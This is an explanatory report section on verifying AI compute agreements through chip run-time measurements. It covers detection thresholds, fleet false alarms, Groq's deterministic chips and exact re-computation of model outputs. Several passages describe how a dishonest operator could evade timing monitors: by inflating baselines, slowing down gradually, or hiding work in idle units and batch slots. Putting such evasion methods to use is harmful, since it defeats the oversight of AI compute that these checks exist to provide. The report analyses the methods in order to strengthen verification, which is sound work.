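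American lawmakers have considered making such checks compulsory. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it does not force manufacturers to build in location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a congressional press release, lists location verification among the requirements. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to add the act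 to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

Delay-based location has the same weakness as a timed computation because it locates whatever device sends the reply, even if that device isn't the GPU being checked. If an operator extracts a GPU's secret key, a cheap computer near the landmark can answer while the GPU is in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose to identify each GPU by physical peculiarities in its hardware instead of a stored key. They recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

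## Deciding when a run is too slow

After timing a run and allowing for network delay, the verifier has to accept or reject the result. In statistical terms, it is deciding which of two distributions the run time came from. An honest prover's run times follow a distribution whose centre and spread the reference model predicts, while a cheating prover's follow one centred on a longer time. The two distributions usually overlap, so some run times could have come from either.

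The verifier chooses a threshold and rejects every run that takes longer. Suppose honest runs take 100 milliseconds on average with a standard deviation of 3, and undeclared work adds 6 milliseconds. With a threshold of 107 milliseconds, the verifier rejects 1 per cent of honest runs (false alarms) but accepts 63 per cent of dishonest runs (missed violations). With a threshold of 103 milliseconds, both error rates are 16 per cent. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. To reduce both, the verifier needs a steadier measurement or a test that cheating slows down more.

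Li and colleagues define the two errors more strictly in their framework for software-based attestation. They call a scheme correct only if an honest prover always passes, and secure if a prover that has changed at least a given share of the memory has at most a given probability of passing. The correctness requirement is unrealistic for GPUs because nobody knows how long the slowest honest run could take. The security requirement is a good model for timing tests because it ties the rate of missed violations to the size of the violation.

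### How many runs the verifier needs

Averaging over several runs makes the measurement steadier. If single runs have standard deviation *s* and their errors are independent, the average of *n* runs has standard deviation *s*/√*n*. Let *a* be the acceptable rate of false alarms and *b* the acceptable rate of missed violations. To keep false alarms to *a*, the threshold has to be *z*<sub>*a*</sub> of these smaller standard deviations above the honest average, where *z*<sub>*a*</sub> is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *a*. The dishonest average has to be another *z*<sub>*b*</sub> above the threshold. If cheating slows the run by *d*, the number of runs is therefore

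*n* = ((*z*<sub>*a*</sub> + *z*<sub>*b*</sub>) × *s* / *d*)<sup>2</sup>

Factories use similar calculations to decide how many products to inspect. *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, derives the calculation for the share of defective items, also using a normal approximation.

For 1 per cent false alarms and 95 per cent detection, *z*<sub>*a*</sub> is 2.33 and *z*<sub>*b*</sub> is 1.64. With 3 per cent noise and a 1 per cent slowdown, *n* is (3.97 × 3)<sup>2</sup>, or about 142. The table applies the formula to tests from earlier sections.

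| Test | Standard deviation of one run | Runs to detect a 1% slowdown | Runs to detect a 5% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE's checksum on one A100 | 0.18% | 1 | 1 |
| Delay function on one T4 | 0.35% | 2 | 1 |
| A job with 3% noise | 3% | 142 | 6 |
| Hash puzzle | 100% | About 158,000 | About 6,300 |

Hash puzzles need so many solutions because the standard deviation of their solution times equals the mean. A slowdown also widens the spread, which raises the number needed from 6,300 to about 6,600. The matrix puzzle has the same distribution. At the mean times measured on the H100, 6,300 solutions would take 25 minutes at the easier setting and 2.3 hours at the harder one.

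Monfared and colleagues propose a decision rule for their processor challenges. The verifier sets a minimum rate of solutions λ, averages the solution times, and accepts the prover if the average is no more than 1/λ. An honest prover working at rate λ would fail about half the time, however many puzzles it solved. The verifier therefore has to set λ below an honest chip's rate, by a margin that depends on the noise. At the error rates used above, 100 puzzles are enough to detect a slowdown of about 48 per cent, and 300 are enough to detect one of about 26 per cent.

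The published algorithm also includes only valid answers in the average, so a prover that was running late could send a wrong answer and have the round ignored. With random puzzles, it could discard its unlucky rounds and look faster than it is. A verifier would have to count wrong and missing answers as failures.

### Where the formula fails

The formula works if errors are independent and roughly normal, with a mean of zero. Run times on real chips can violate all three conditions.

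#### Errors that last from one run to the next

A warm GPU is still warm a second later, so successive errors resemble each other. If the correlation between neighbouring runs is ρ and fades by the same factor with each further run, *n* runs contain about as much information as

*n* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the 142 runs are worth only 7 or 8, and the verifier would need about 2,700. Spacing the runs out is more efficient. If the correlation is 0.9 between runs one second apart, it falls to 0.002 between runs a minute apart, and 142 runs are enough again.

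#### A constant offset for each chip

The lasting speed differences that Sinha and colleagues found between chips do not average out. If these offsets have a standard deviation *o* across the fleet and the verifier uses one threshold for all chips, the smallest slowdown it can detect is

*d* = (*z*<sub>*a*</sub> + *z*<sub>*b*</sub>) × √(*s*<sup>2</sup>/*n* + *o*<sup>2</sup>)

With offsets of 2 per cent, the 142 runs that should have been enough to detect a 1 per cent slowdown are enough only if the slowdown is at least 8 per cent. Even a million runs would hardly lower that threshold, because *o* does not depend on *n*. An error in the reference model has the same effect, but shifts the result for every chip at once.

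#### Long tails

Honest runs are occasionally far slower than a normal distribution would predict, for example when the host interrupts the job. Suppose this happens in one run out of 1,000 and adds 20 per cent to the run time. With normally distributed noise of 1 per cent, a threshold 5 per cent above the average would almost never cause a false alarm, but the interruptions cause one in every 1,000 runs on average.

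Instead of assuming that run times follow a normal distribution, the verifier can time a sample of honest runs and set the threshold at the time that only a chosen share of them exceed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) sets its threshold this way from simulated power data, because the distribution of its test score has no known formula, and notes that a working verifier would have to use real data. But a sample of 100 runs is too small to set a threshold that 0.5 per cent of honest runs exceed, since it would contain an average of only 0.5 runs above that threshold.

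### False alarms across a fleet

Testing ten thousand chips once an hour means 240,000 tests a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, roughly the rate that Ivanov and colleagues accept for SAGE, would produce 1,200 false alarms a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

Most of the alarms would also be false. If ten of the chips were cheating and each test detected them 95 per cent of the time, they would cause 228 genuine alarms a day, or 16 per cent of the total. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise argues that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of software that watches computer systems for attackers.

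If the noise were normally distributed, the verifier would need a threshold about 5.6 standard deviations above the average to have only one false alarm a year in 88 million tests. A single test would then be much less likely to detect cheating. A chip that cheating slows by four standard deviations would fail 92 per cent of tests at the 0.5 per cent threshold, but only 6 per cent at the stricter one. With 3 per cent noise, the slowdown needed for a single test to reach 95 per cent detection would be 22 per cent, up from 13 per cent. A prover whose cheating slowed the chip by four standard deviations all day would still have a 75 per cent chance of failing at least one of its 24 tests, as long as their errors were independent.

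If each hourly test averages many short runs, it can meet the stricter false-alarm rate and still detect a 1 per cent slowdown with only 471 runs instead of 142. This assumes that the noise is still normally distributed 5.6 standard deviations from the average, where almost nobody has data. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, we can be sure only that no more than 1 run in 32 lies that far above the average.

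#### Retests

In the example with ten cheating chips, a cheating chip raises about 23 alarms a day, while an honest chip raises one every eight days. The verifier can therefore do much better by looking at several results from the same chip. If it acts only after three failures in a row, the 0.5 per cent threshold gives about 11 false accusations a year across the fleet. Kimpson uses a similar rule for power measurements, raising an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look wrong.

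This calculation again assumes that errors are independent. If an honest chip that has just failed has a 50 per cent chance of failing again, perhaps because it is hot, three failures in a row happen 300 times a day. Waiting for the chip to cool makes the retests more independent. It also makes them harder to predict, which is useful because a prover that expects an immediate retest can stop its hidden work until the retest is over.

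A verifier that allows retests has to record earlier failures and count them against the program. Ivanov and colleagues restart SAGE's check after a false alarm. If the verifier allows unlimited restarts, an altered program that passes 7 per cent of the time, as estimated earlier, will pass after about 14 attempts on average.

#### Sequential tests

A verifier can also decide after each run whether it has enough evidence to stop. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a running score of how much better the dishonest distribution fits the results than the honest one does. The verifier stops when the score passes an upper or a lower limit. In the example that needed 142 runs, this test needs about 52 runs on average if the prover is honest and 75 if the prover is cheating by the expected amount.

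For permanent monitoring, a cumulative sum test is more suitable. If run *i* takes *x*<sub>*i*</sub> per cent longer than expected, the verifier updates its score *S* as follows:

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *d* × (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *d*/2) / *s*<sup>2</sup>)

The score usually falls back to zero when runs are honest and gradually rises when they are slowed by more than *d*/2. With *d* = 1 and *s* = 3, setting the alarm at a score of 18.3 would keep false alarms across the 10,000 chips to about one a year. A 1 per cent slowdown would set off the alarm after roughly 330 hourly tests, or two weeks, and one of 5 per cent after a day and a half. These figures again assume normal, independent noise.

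#### Per-chip baselines

A chip that is always 2 per cent slow would eventually set off the cumulative alarm, so the verifier still needs a separate baseline for each chip. The baseline is an average of *m* runs and has its own error, so the verifier has to replace 1/*n* in the sample-size calculation with 1/*n* + 1/*m*. With a baseline of 1,000 runs, the example needs 166 later runs instead of 142. With a baseline of 100 runs, no number of later runs is enough, because the error in the baseline alone is too large.

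Those runs also need to cover different days. Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of power measurements of a GPU generating text. The reference wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the rest of the same recording and 29 per cent of recordings from other days. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for run time on current AI chips.

### Turning the allowance into hidden work

Whatever method the verifier uses, the slowdown it tolerates leaves the prover some spare computing capacity. If the prover can use all of it, a 3 per cent allowance across 100,000 chips equals the work of about 3,000 chips.

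An American executive order temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). At the H100's peak 16-bit rate, 3,000 chips would take about 390 days to perform that many. At 40 per cent of the peak, which is more realistic for training, they would take more than two and a half years. The allowance is therefore too small for the largest hidden training runs, but ample for smaller models.

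#### Whether small fragments are useful

Three per cent of a second is 30 milliseconds. A prover could not load a training job from the host's memory in that time, since moving 10 GB over the PCIe link takes about 156 milliseconds. The prover would have to leave the job in HBM, where a residency test might reveal it. Chips that train one model together must also exchange results, so their gaps would have to coincide or they would spend much of the time waiting for each other. Independent tasks, such as generating training examples with a small model, would suit these gaps better.

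The prover may be able to combine the fragments into one block. If the verifier checks only the average run time over a day, the prover can use the whole 3 per cent at once, with all 100,000 chips doing undeclared work for 43 minutes. To prevent this, the verifier must also limit how long each run can take.

A limit on individual runs is not enough either. A prover can see how quickly each declared run is going and add just enough hidden work to finish below the threshold. With 3 per cent noise and a threshold of 5.6 standard deviations, the hidden work could take nearly 17 per cent of the declared run time on average. The run times would then bunch just under the threshold, which a verifier would notice from their average or their distribution. Under the cumulative sum test described above, only slowdowns of less than 0.5 per cent can continue indefinitely, though in a fleet of 100,000 chips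 that still allows hidden work equivalent to the output of up to 500 chips.

The verifier could look for smaller slowdowns by averaging run times across the fleet. With 3 per cent noise, the average of one run on each of 100,000 chips has a standard deviation of about 0.01 per cent, so a slowdown of 0.1 per cent would be obvious. But a driver update or a warm week could slow an honest fleet by the same amount.

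#### When the allowance understates the hidden work

Hidden work can also amount to more computation than the time allowance suggests. Kimpson and colleagues point out that it may use a faster number format than the declared job. An A100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so it can do as many 8-bit operations in 3 per cent of the run time as 16-bit operations in 6 per cent. Work that uses idle parts of the chip, such as arithmetic during a memory-bound job, may add almost no run time.

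Kimpson and colleagues made a full conversion of this kind for power measurements. They measured how much the energy per operation and the idle power of an A100 can vary, then assumed that the cheat gets the most favourable value of each. They bounded the hidden work by the energy this variation can explain and the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the bound was 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format, so power measurements could not rule out hidden work exceeding that capacity. A schedule they constructed could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. Their tightest set of restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work, reduced the bound to 0.059 times capacity, which across 100,000 chips would still equal the work of 5,900.

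A timing test would need the same calculation for each declared job.

### A prover that influences the baseline

The allowance is larger still if the prover can affect the measurements the verifier uses to calculate it. The prover can lower the power cap while the verifier records the baseline, or it can run undeclared work during the recording and continue that work afterwards without appearing slow.

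A prover may attract less attention by delaying only a few of the runs used to set the threshold. Suppose a verifier records 100 runs and sets its threshold 2.5 standard deviations above their average. If the runs are all honest, with an average of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 102.5 milliseconds. If the prover delays five of them by 10 milliseconds, the average rises to 100.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4, which moves the threshold to 106.5 milliseconds. The allowance over the honest average grows from 2.5 to 6.5 milliseconds.

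Kimpson demonstrated this problem in power measurements, using a threshold that 5 per cent of the reference windows would exceed. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 reference windows reduced detection of one hidden training run from 100 per cent to zero. The added windows made up just over 5 per cent of the total, so the threshold rose into the range of the training scores. The higher threshold also caused fewer false alarms, so the verifier saw no sign of a problem.

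An honest mistake can do the same damage. Kimpson's method trains on recordings of permitted work, then sets the threshold from separate recordings. When it was trained only on text generation but the separate recordings also included an idle GPU, the idle periods looked so unusual that they raised the threshold above the scores for hidden training. A verifier could make a similar mistake in a timing test by using one threshold for short and long prompts, since a threshold high enough for the long prompts would leave time for hidden work during the short ones.

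The verifier can discover such a failure with a positive control, which means running work it knows is forbidden and checking that the alarm goes off. The control has to resemble what a cheat would do. In Kimpson's experiment with the 18 added windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of openly run training but missed the hidden run completely.

A prover could also slow down gradually. If the verifier regularly updates its baseline from recent runs, to allow for ageing and software changes, a prover could slow down by 0.1 per cent a week, and the run time the verifier accepts would grow by more than 5 per cent in a year. The verifier can limit this by also comparing each chip with its original baseline and with trusted chips of the same model, and by asking for an explanation when the run times diverge.

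### What a validation study would have to report

No published study provides what a verifier needs to set a threshold for AI chips. Monfared and colleagues have run the most relevant GPU experiments. They give no error rates but note that one could estimate them for a given deployment.

A study to fill this gap would first have to time honest runs of realistic declared jobs, including busy language-model services, not only runs on an idle GPU. It would need to test many chips of the same model at different temperatures and on different days. It could then report separately how much one chip varies from run to run, how long its errors last, and how much chips differ from each other. A single standard deviation would not separate these quantities, which determine whether averaging works.

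The false-alarm rate needs an upper limit as well as an estimate. If none of *N* independent honest runs causes an alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand runs without an alarm would therefore be compatible with a rate of 0.3 per cent, or 720 false alarms a day in the fleet of 10,000 chips tested hourly. Showing directly that the fleet would have at most one false alarm a year would take about 260 million honest runs without an alarm, or three years of testing. Any claim about such low rates would have to rest on an assumption about the tail of the run-time distribution, and the study should publish its slowest honest runs so that others can check that assumption.

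To measure missed violations, the study would have to report how the detection rate changes with the number of hidden operations, for several kinds of work that use different parts of the chip. It should set its thresholds using data from one group of chips and days, and test them on different chips and days. Kimpson used separate days to develop the method, set the threshold and run the final test, but measured some detection rates on the development data.

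The hardest case would be a prover that knows the threshold and adjusts its undeclared work to stay below it. Neither Monfared and colleagues nor Kimpson tested such a prover. A convincing study would give a separate team control of the machine, including during the baseline measurements, and report how much undeclared work the team completed before the verifier raised an alarm.

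## Chips built to take the same time on every run

Setting a threshold is hard largely because a GPU's run time varies even when nobody is cheating. Some chips are designed to avoid most of this variation. They have timing determinism, which means that the same program takes the same number of clock cycles on every run. This would give a verifier a sharper reference time. Timing determinism is easily confused with numerical determinism, which means that the same program gives the same output, bit for bit, on every run, so a verifier can check answers by repeating the work.

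A computer can have deterministic timing without numerical determinism, and vice versa. Ordinary GPUs often have only numerical determinism. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* explains that a GPU's scheduler advances whichever groups of threads are ready, and which ones are ready depends on the state of the caches, the memory and the clock. Two runs of the same kernel therefore take different times, but in most kernels the software fixes the order of the additions, so the answers match. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead does a model's arithmetic in whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order. Its matrix multiplication gave identical bits on a CPU and a GPU, which run at different speeds.

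A chip with a fixed schedule could use a physical noise source to choose each word of a reply. Every run would take the same number of cycles, but the replies would differ.

### How Groq's chip fixes the cycle of every operation

Most processors gain speed from hardware that reacts to events while a program runs. With a cache, for example, the speed of a read depends on what ran before. In speculative execution, the processor predicts which way a program will branch, starts on the next instructions early, and loses time if the prediction is wrong. When several units request the same memory or connection, a circuit called an arbiter selects which goes first. Abts, Ross and colleagues note in *Think Fast* (2020) that caches and branch predictors greatly improve performance but put no bound on the worst case.

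The Tensor Streaming Processor (TSP), a chip from the start-up Groq, has no caches or arbiters. *ADSEQ* (2025), a study that tested the chip on simulated networks of neurons, adds that it has no control flow, so there are no branches to guess. Instead, the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, decides in advance where every piece of data goes in the chip's 220 MiB (about 230 MB) of memory and in which cycle each instruction starts.

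The chip's units stand in columns, each of which does one kind of work, such as storing data or multiplying matrices. Data moves across the chip by one step per cycle, and each column works on it as it passes. An instruction takes

*T* = *N* + *d* + δ

cycles. Here *N* is the number of tiles in the column, which start one cycle after another, *d* is the number of cycles the operation itself needs, and δ is the number of cycles the result takes to reach the next unit. With 20 tiles, an operation of 4 cycles and a distance of 7 cycles, the total is 31. The compiler uses these figures to make data meet at the right moment. If an addition needs one number from memory 5 cycles away and another from 12 cycles away, the compiler starts the second read 7 cycles before the first.

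The chip has 144 separate queues of instructions, and the compiler keeps track of them all in every cycle. When a unit has nothing to do, the compiler gives it an instruction to wait for between one and about 65,000 cycles. Abts and colleagues think this is probably the most common instruction. The chip also avoids shortcuts such as skipping zeros, which would make run time depend on the data.

Because everything was scheduled in advance, the chip's designers could state the exact time of each layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model that took 49 microseconds per image. They also projected the speed of two deeper versions to the exact clock cycle, because these mostly repeat layers of the same kind. The paper gives no measurements to check those projections against.

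#### Keeping many chips in step

A single TSP has too little memory for a large language model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the number needed for a model with 70 billion weights at about 576. Each chip has its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. If two differed by 20 parts per million, the chips would be 20 cycles apart after a million cycles, which is about a thousandth of a second. Abts, Kimmell and colleagues (2022), in *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning*, explain how Groq keeps the chips together:

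1. Each chip has a counter that restarts every 252 cycles. A chip sends its count to a neighbour, which sends it straight back, and the chip works out the delay of the link.
2. One chip in each pair acts as the parent. The other adjusts its counter to match the parent's, allowing for the delay. A tree of such pairs connects the whole system.
3. To start a program, the parent sends a message when its counter restarts, and both chips begin at a later restart.
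4. A second counter on each chip counts local cycles without any adjustment. At scheduled moments the chips pause, and each lengthens or shortens its pause by the difference between its two counters.

In 100,000 measurements on each of seven links, the average delay was about 217 cycles, with a standard deviation of less than 3. The chips are therefore synchronized to within a few cycles, and the pauses compensate for the remaining difference.

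The compiler also schedules the network between the chips, setting in advance when each piece of data crosses each link, so nothing has to queue. Groq's links carry extra bits that let the receiver repair small errors without delay, whereas in an ordinary network the sender has to resend damaged data, which takes extra time.

#### Timing the system from its host

To test how predictable the system was, Abts and colleagues ran BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, 24,240 times on four chips. They included the time to move data between the chips and the host over PCIe. About 99 per cent of runs took less than 1,225 microseconds, and all finished within 1,300. Abts and colleagues attribute the variation to the PCIe transfers. The compiler's estimate was within 2 per cent of the measured time in most cases.

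An outside observer would thus see run times vary by several per cent on a chip whose timing is supposed to be exact to the cycle. By comparison, SAGE's half-second runs on an ordinary A100 had a standard deviation of only 0.18 per cent. But the delay on Groq's system comes from moving data in and out, so it matters less in a longer test, as network jitter does. If the data is already on the chips, an extra 75 microseconds is 0.015 per cent of a half-second run.

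### Predictable timing in aircraft and cars

Engineers who build controllers for car brakes and aircraft have long needed predictable run times. They usually work with worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a given processor for any permitted input. They either calculate an upper bound from a model of the processor and the program's slowest path, or measure many runs and add a margin. When they calculate a bound for a processor with caches, they have to assume a slow memory access wherever they cannot rule one out, so the bound may be far longer than a typical run.

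Precision-timed processors, which Stephen Edwards and Edward Lee proposed in the 2000s, make timing part of the hardware's specified behavior. In typical designs, several threads run in a fixed rotation so that one cannot delay another, and memory managed by the program replaces the caches. A program can also include an instruction that waits until a set time has passed.

These methods protect against a program that takes too long, but a verifier must also consider one that could have finished sooner. A brake controller is safe if it always responds within 10 milliseconds, even if it usually needs only 6. A verifier that used 10 milliseconds as its limit would never accuse an honest prover, but it would usually leave 4 milliseconds of slack. A waiting instruction could make every run last exactly 10 milliseconds without removing that slack, so a constant run time is no evidence that the chip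 was busy throughout.

### What is in production in 2026

NVIDIA now sells chips based on Groq's design. In December 2025, the two companies made a deal reported at about $20 billion. The survey of accelerators describes it as a non-exclusive licence under which Groq's founder and core engineers joined NVIDIA. The resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, entered full production in August 2026, according to Avcıoğlu's *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (2026). Each rack holds 256 chips, with 500 MB of memory per chip. The cloud company Nebius is due to be running the racks later in 2026.

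NVIDIA writes that the racks use a "deterministic execution model", in which the compiler can see the individual computing units of all 256 chips. But the racks do only part of the work of running a language model. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs process the prompts and the Groq chips generate the replies. According to a summary on daily.dev, the GPUs also handle attention during generation, so each token needs both kinds of chip. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes trays that combine eight Groq chips with a host CPU and a network card. So the time a user waits for a token still depends on hardware without a fixed schedule.

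Avcıoğlu notes that GPUs can both train models and generate text, while the Groq chips mainly generate text. An inspector looking for hidden training would still deal mostly with GPUs.

### What a verifier would gain

A verifier with the right compiler could predict how many cycles a program takes without timing a sample of honest runs. Groq's *Determinism and the Tensor Streaming Processor* states that the total execution time is known once the program is compiled, so the verifier could have a reference time before the prover starts. Heat and manufacturing differences could change the clock speed but not the number of cycles. Most of the timing noise that makes averaging necessary on a GPU would disappear, at least if the run is timed by a clock next to the chip.

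The reference time is exact only for one compiled version of the program. Abts and colleagues cut about 5,500 cycles from their ResNet-50 program, roughly a tenth of its run time, by rearranging its data in memory. In the 2022 paper, an improved compiler made BERT-Large about 26 per cent faster. If the verifier timed the slower version, a prover running the faster one would have a tenth to a fifth of that time free for other work. The verifier therefore has to specify the compiled program, not just the model.

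The clock frequency is another source of uncertainty, because the schedule gives a number of cycles that the verifier must convert to seconds. The first TSP had a nominal frequency of 900 megahertz, but some figures in the 2020 paper assume 1 gigahertz. As on a GPU, the verifier would need a trustworthy way to fix or measure the frequency.

Most memory errors don't affect the timing, because the chip repairs single-bit errors without changing the schedule. It can detect larger errors but not repair them, so the system then repeats the whole calculation, and a run that should take one second takes at least two. A prover could blame a late answer on such an error, but a verifier that counted these claims would soon notice if they were too frequent.

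#### Idle units in a fixed schedule

The compiled schedule shows exactly which units are idle in each cycle, which nobody can predict as precisely on a GPU. In ResNet-50, for example, many blocks of weights are 256 by 256, while each of the TSP's matrix units holds 320 by 320, so such a block uses only 64 per cent of the unit.

Abts and colleagues trained a wider version of ResNet-50 that uses this spare capacity by filling the matrix units. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 77.2 per cent, with the same compute and latency, so a verifier timing the chip could not distinguish the two models. Timing determinism makes the idle units visible, but a dishonest prover could also use them by replacing waiting instructions with instructions for hidden work, as long as the extra data fitted into the memory and the gaps in the schedule. The run would still take the expected number of cycles.

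The TSP's fixed schedule changes what the verifier has to check. On a GPU, a hidden job can run as a separate process without altering the declared program. On the TSP, all the units follow one schedule fixed in advance, so any hidden work done during a declared run has to be part of the loaded instructions. A verifier that could confirm every loaded instruction would know everything the chip did during that run. The schedule does not cover the time between runs, when the prover could load something else.

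Confirming the instructions is difficult for the same reasons as on other chips. A signed report requires trust in a key, and a timed checksum can miss an alteration that uses only idle units. The verifier could have the compiler replace the waiting instructions with challenge calculations, so that every unit does work the verifier can check. This would use more electricity, and neither of Groq's papers tests it.

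### Repeating a calculation exactly

Cankaya's 2026 work on bit-exact verification shows the conditions under which ordinary GPUs give numerically deterministic results. It separates two reasons why a language model's numbers change. Usually, each configuration repeats its own results exactly, but different configurations add numbers in a different order and so round differently. Two runs of the same configuration rarely differ.

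Cankaya found only one cause of such differences, an operation called an atomic addition. It lets many threads add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on the GPU's scheduler and affects how the sum is rounded, so the rounding varies with the timing.

The experiments used rented NVIDIA GPUs and two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without special settings for determinism. Cankaya repeated runs with the same GPU type, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model, typically on prompts of 10,000 tokens, and the resulting numbers matched in every bit. Two A100s from different cloud providers also gave identical results, although one was a PCIe card and the other an SXM module.

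The exceptions were some models whose weights had been rounded to integers. Qwen 3 8B repeated exactly with one kernel for such weights but not with another, whose code contains atomic additions. Several mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, repeated exactly on texts of about 120,000 tokens. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only one tested that did not, and Cankaya traced this to its 4-bit integer weights.

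The verifier can also repeat the work with Cankaya's CPU emulator, which reproduced about 71 million intermediate values from an attention layer with no differences. But the emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which most leading developers use. The experiments also did not include training, where atomic additions are more common. Deterministic alternatives to these additions exist, and according to Cankaya, developers of the largest models already prefer them because they make training more stable.

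Anyone repeating the work also needs the random seed and the decoding settings, which affect the words a model outputs. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for settling disputes by re-running a model, lists both among the inputs that the two sides must share. When these inputs are the same, two honest runs produce identical text, so a simple comparison can settle the dispute.

#### Checking a sample

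The verifier can check a random sample of the prover's records. If a share *p* of them is false, the chance that a sample of *k* records contains at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one false record, whether the prover has kept a million records or a trillion. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would occupy about 3 server CPUs for a day. Emulating a GPU's rounding would raise this to at least 30 CPUs. Either number is small for a service that handles trillions of tokens.

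### The cost of freezing the software

Repeating a computation exactly seems to require both sides to freeze everything from the GPU driver to the kernels, but AI companies update their software constantly. A busy service also changes its batch size from moment to moment, which can change how results are rounded.

One solution is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels to get identical output from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs. According to Cankaya, this reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from its own batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that a fixed order prevents GPUs from using the parallelism they were built for, and that engineers would have to write and maintain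 new versions of most kernels. It proposes generating tokens in the usual way, then checking them by replaying them in a batch of fixed size before releasing them to the user.

Cankaya replies that none of this is necessary, because common engines already repeat exactly if the verifier knows the conditions. Most of these conditions stay the same while a service runs, so the prover has to record only the batch size for each pass through the model. If the engine processes new prompts and continues existing replies in the same pass, the prover also has to record the length and stage of each request. These records are much smaller than the text itself.

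The reply is stronger on the loss of speed than on the upkeep. The prover can update its software at any time, but the verifier has to keep a working copy of every version for as long as it might want to check the records. An emulator also needs a catalogue of the kernels used on each type of GPU, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how NVIDIA's library selects them.

Making the output less sensitive to these conditions also removes evidence. Batch-invariant kernels produce the same output at every batch size, so the verifier cannot use the output to check the declared batch size. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on batch size. Exact integer arithmetic would also remove the rounding differences that distinguish one type of chip from another.

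### What was computed and what else ran

Exact re-computation can reveal a substituted model or a false batch size, but not a hidden job that leaves the recorded outputs unchanged. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, therefore combines re-computation of random samples with separate measures against hidden work, such as accounting for the hardware's resources and wiping its memory.

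Cankaya found that the number of other requests in a batch could affect a reply's rounding, but their content never did. A verifier can therefore help protect privacy by repeating one conversation with meaningless text in the other places. But a prover could declare a batch of 32, record 31 conversations and use the last place for a hidden request, and every recorded answer would still be correct to the last bit. The verifier therefore also has to check that the number of records matches the batch size.

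Run time can help to account for time that the records leave unexplained. Suppose re-computation confirms the records for one GPU, and the reference model predicts that the work they describe would take 51 minutes in total. If the records cover an hour, 9 minutes remain unexplained. The GPU may have been waiting for requests or running something else. The verifier could calculate the 51 minutes almost exactly for a chip with timing determinism, given the clock frequency, but on a GPU a 3 per cent error in the prediction would change the total by about a minute and a half.

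Neither method accounts for units that were idle during the 51 minutes, such as the arithmetic units in a memory-bound job.

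## Run time as evidence in agreements on AI computing

Run time is evidence about one chip during one task. An agreement to limit AI training would cover many thousands of chips for months or years, including chips in buildings that inspectors have never entered. Timing evidence would therefore have to be part of a larger system of records, sensors and inspections.

### What an agreement would have to verify

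Baker, Kulp and colleagues break the problem into four goals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. The table lists each goal and what timed tests could contribute to it.

| Goal | What timing can contribute | What remains open |
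|---|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came about as claimed | Evidence that hardware at least as fast as declared did the work after the challenge arrived | Whether the model and data were the declared ones |
| Declared models, data and code comply with the rules | Nothing | The whole question |
| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Evidence that a declared job or a challenge used most of a chip's capacity | Idle units, free memory and the time between tests |
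| Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Nothing | The whole question |

Timing does not help with the second goal, because a training run on forbidden data takes as long as one on the same amount of permitted data. It does not help with the fourth, because inspectors cannot time a machine that never responds.

Other methods also struggle to find hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under ten months. An electricity company would notice a 10-megawatt load but could not tell from its size that it was for AI computing, and the operator could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements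 About AI Development* that inspectors should mainly track the chips and their supply chain, partly because secret data centres are hard to detect.

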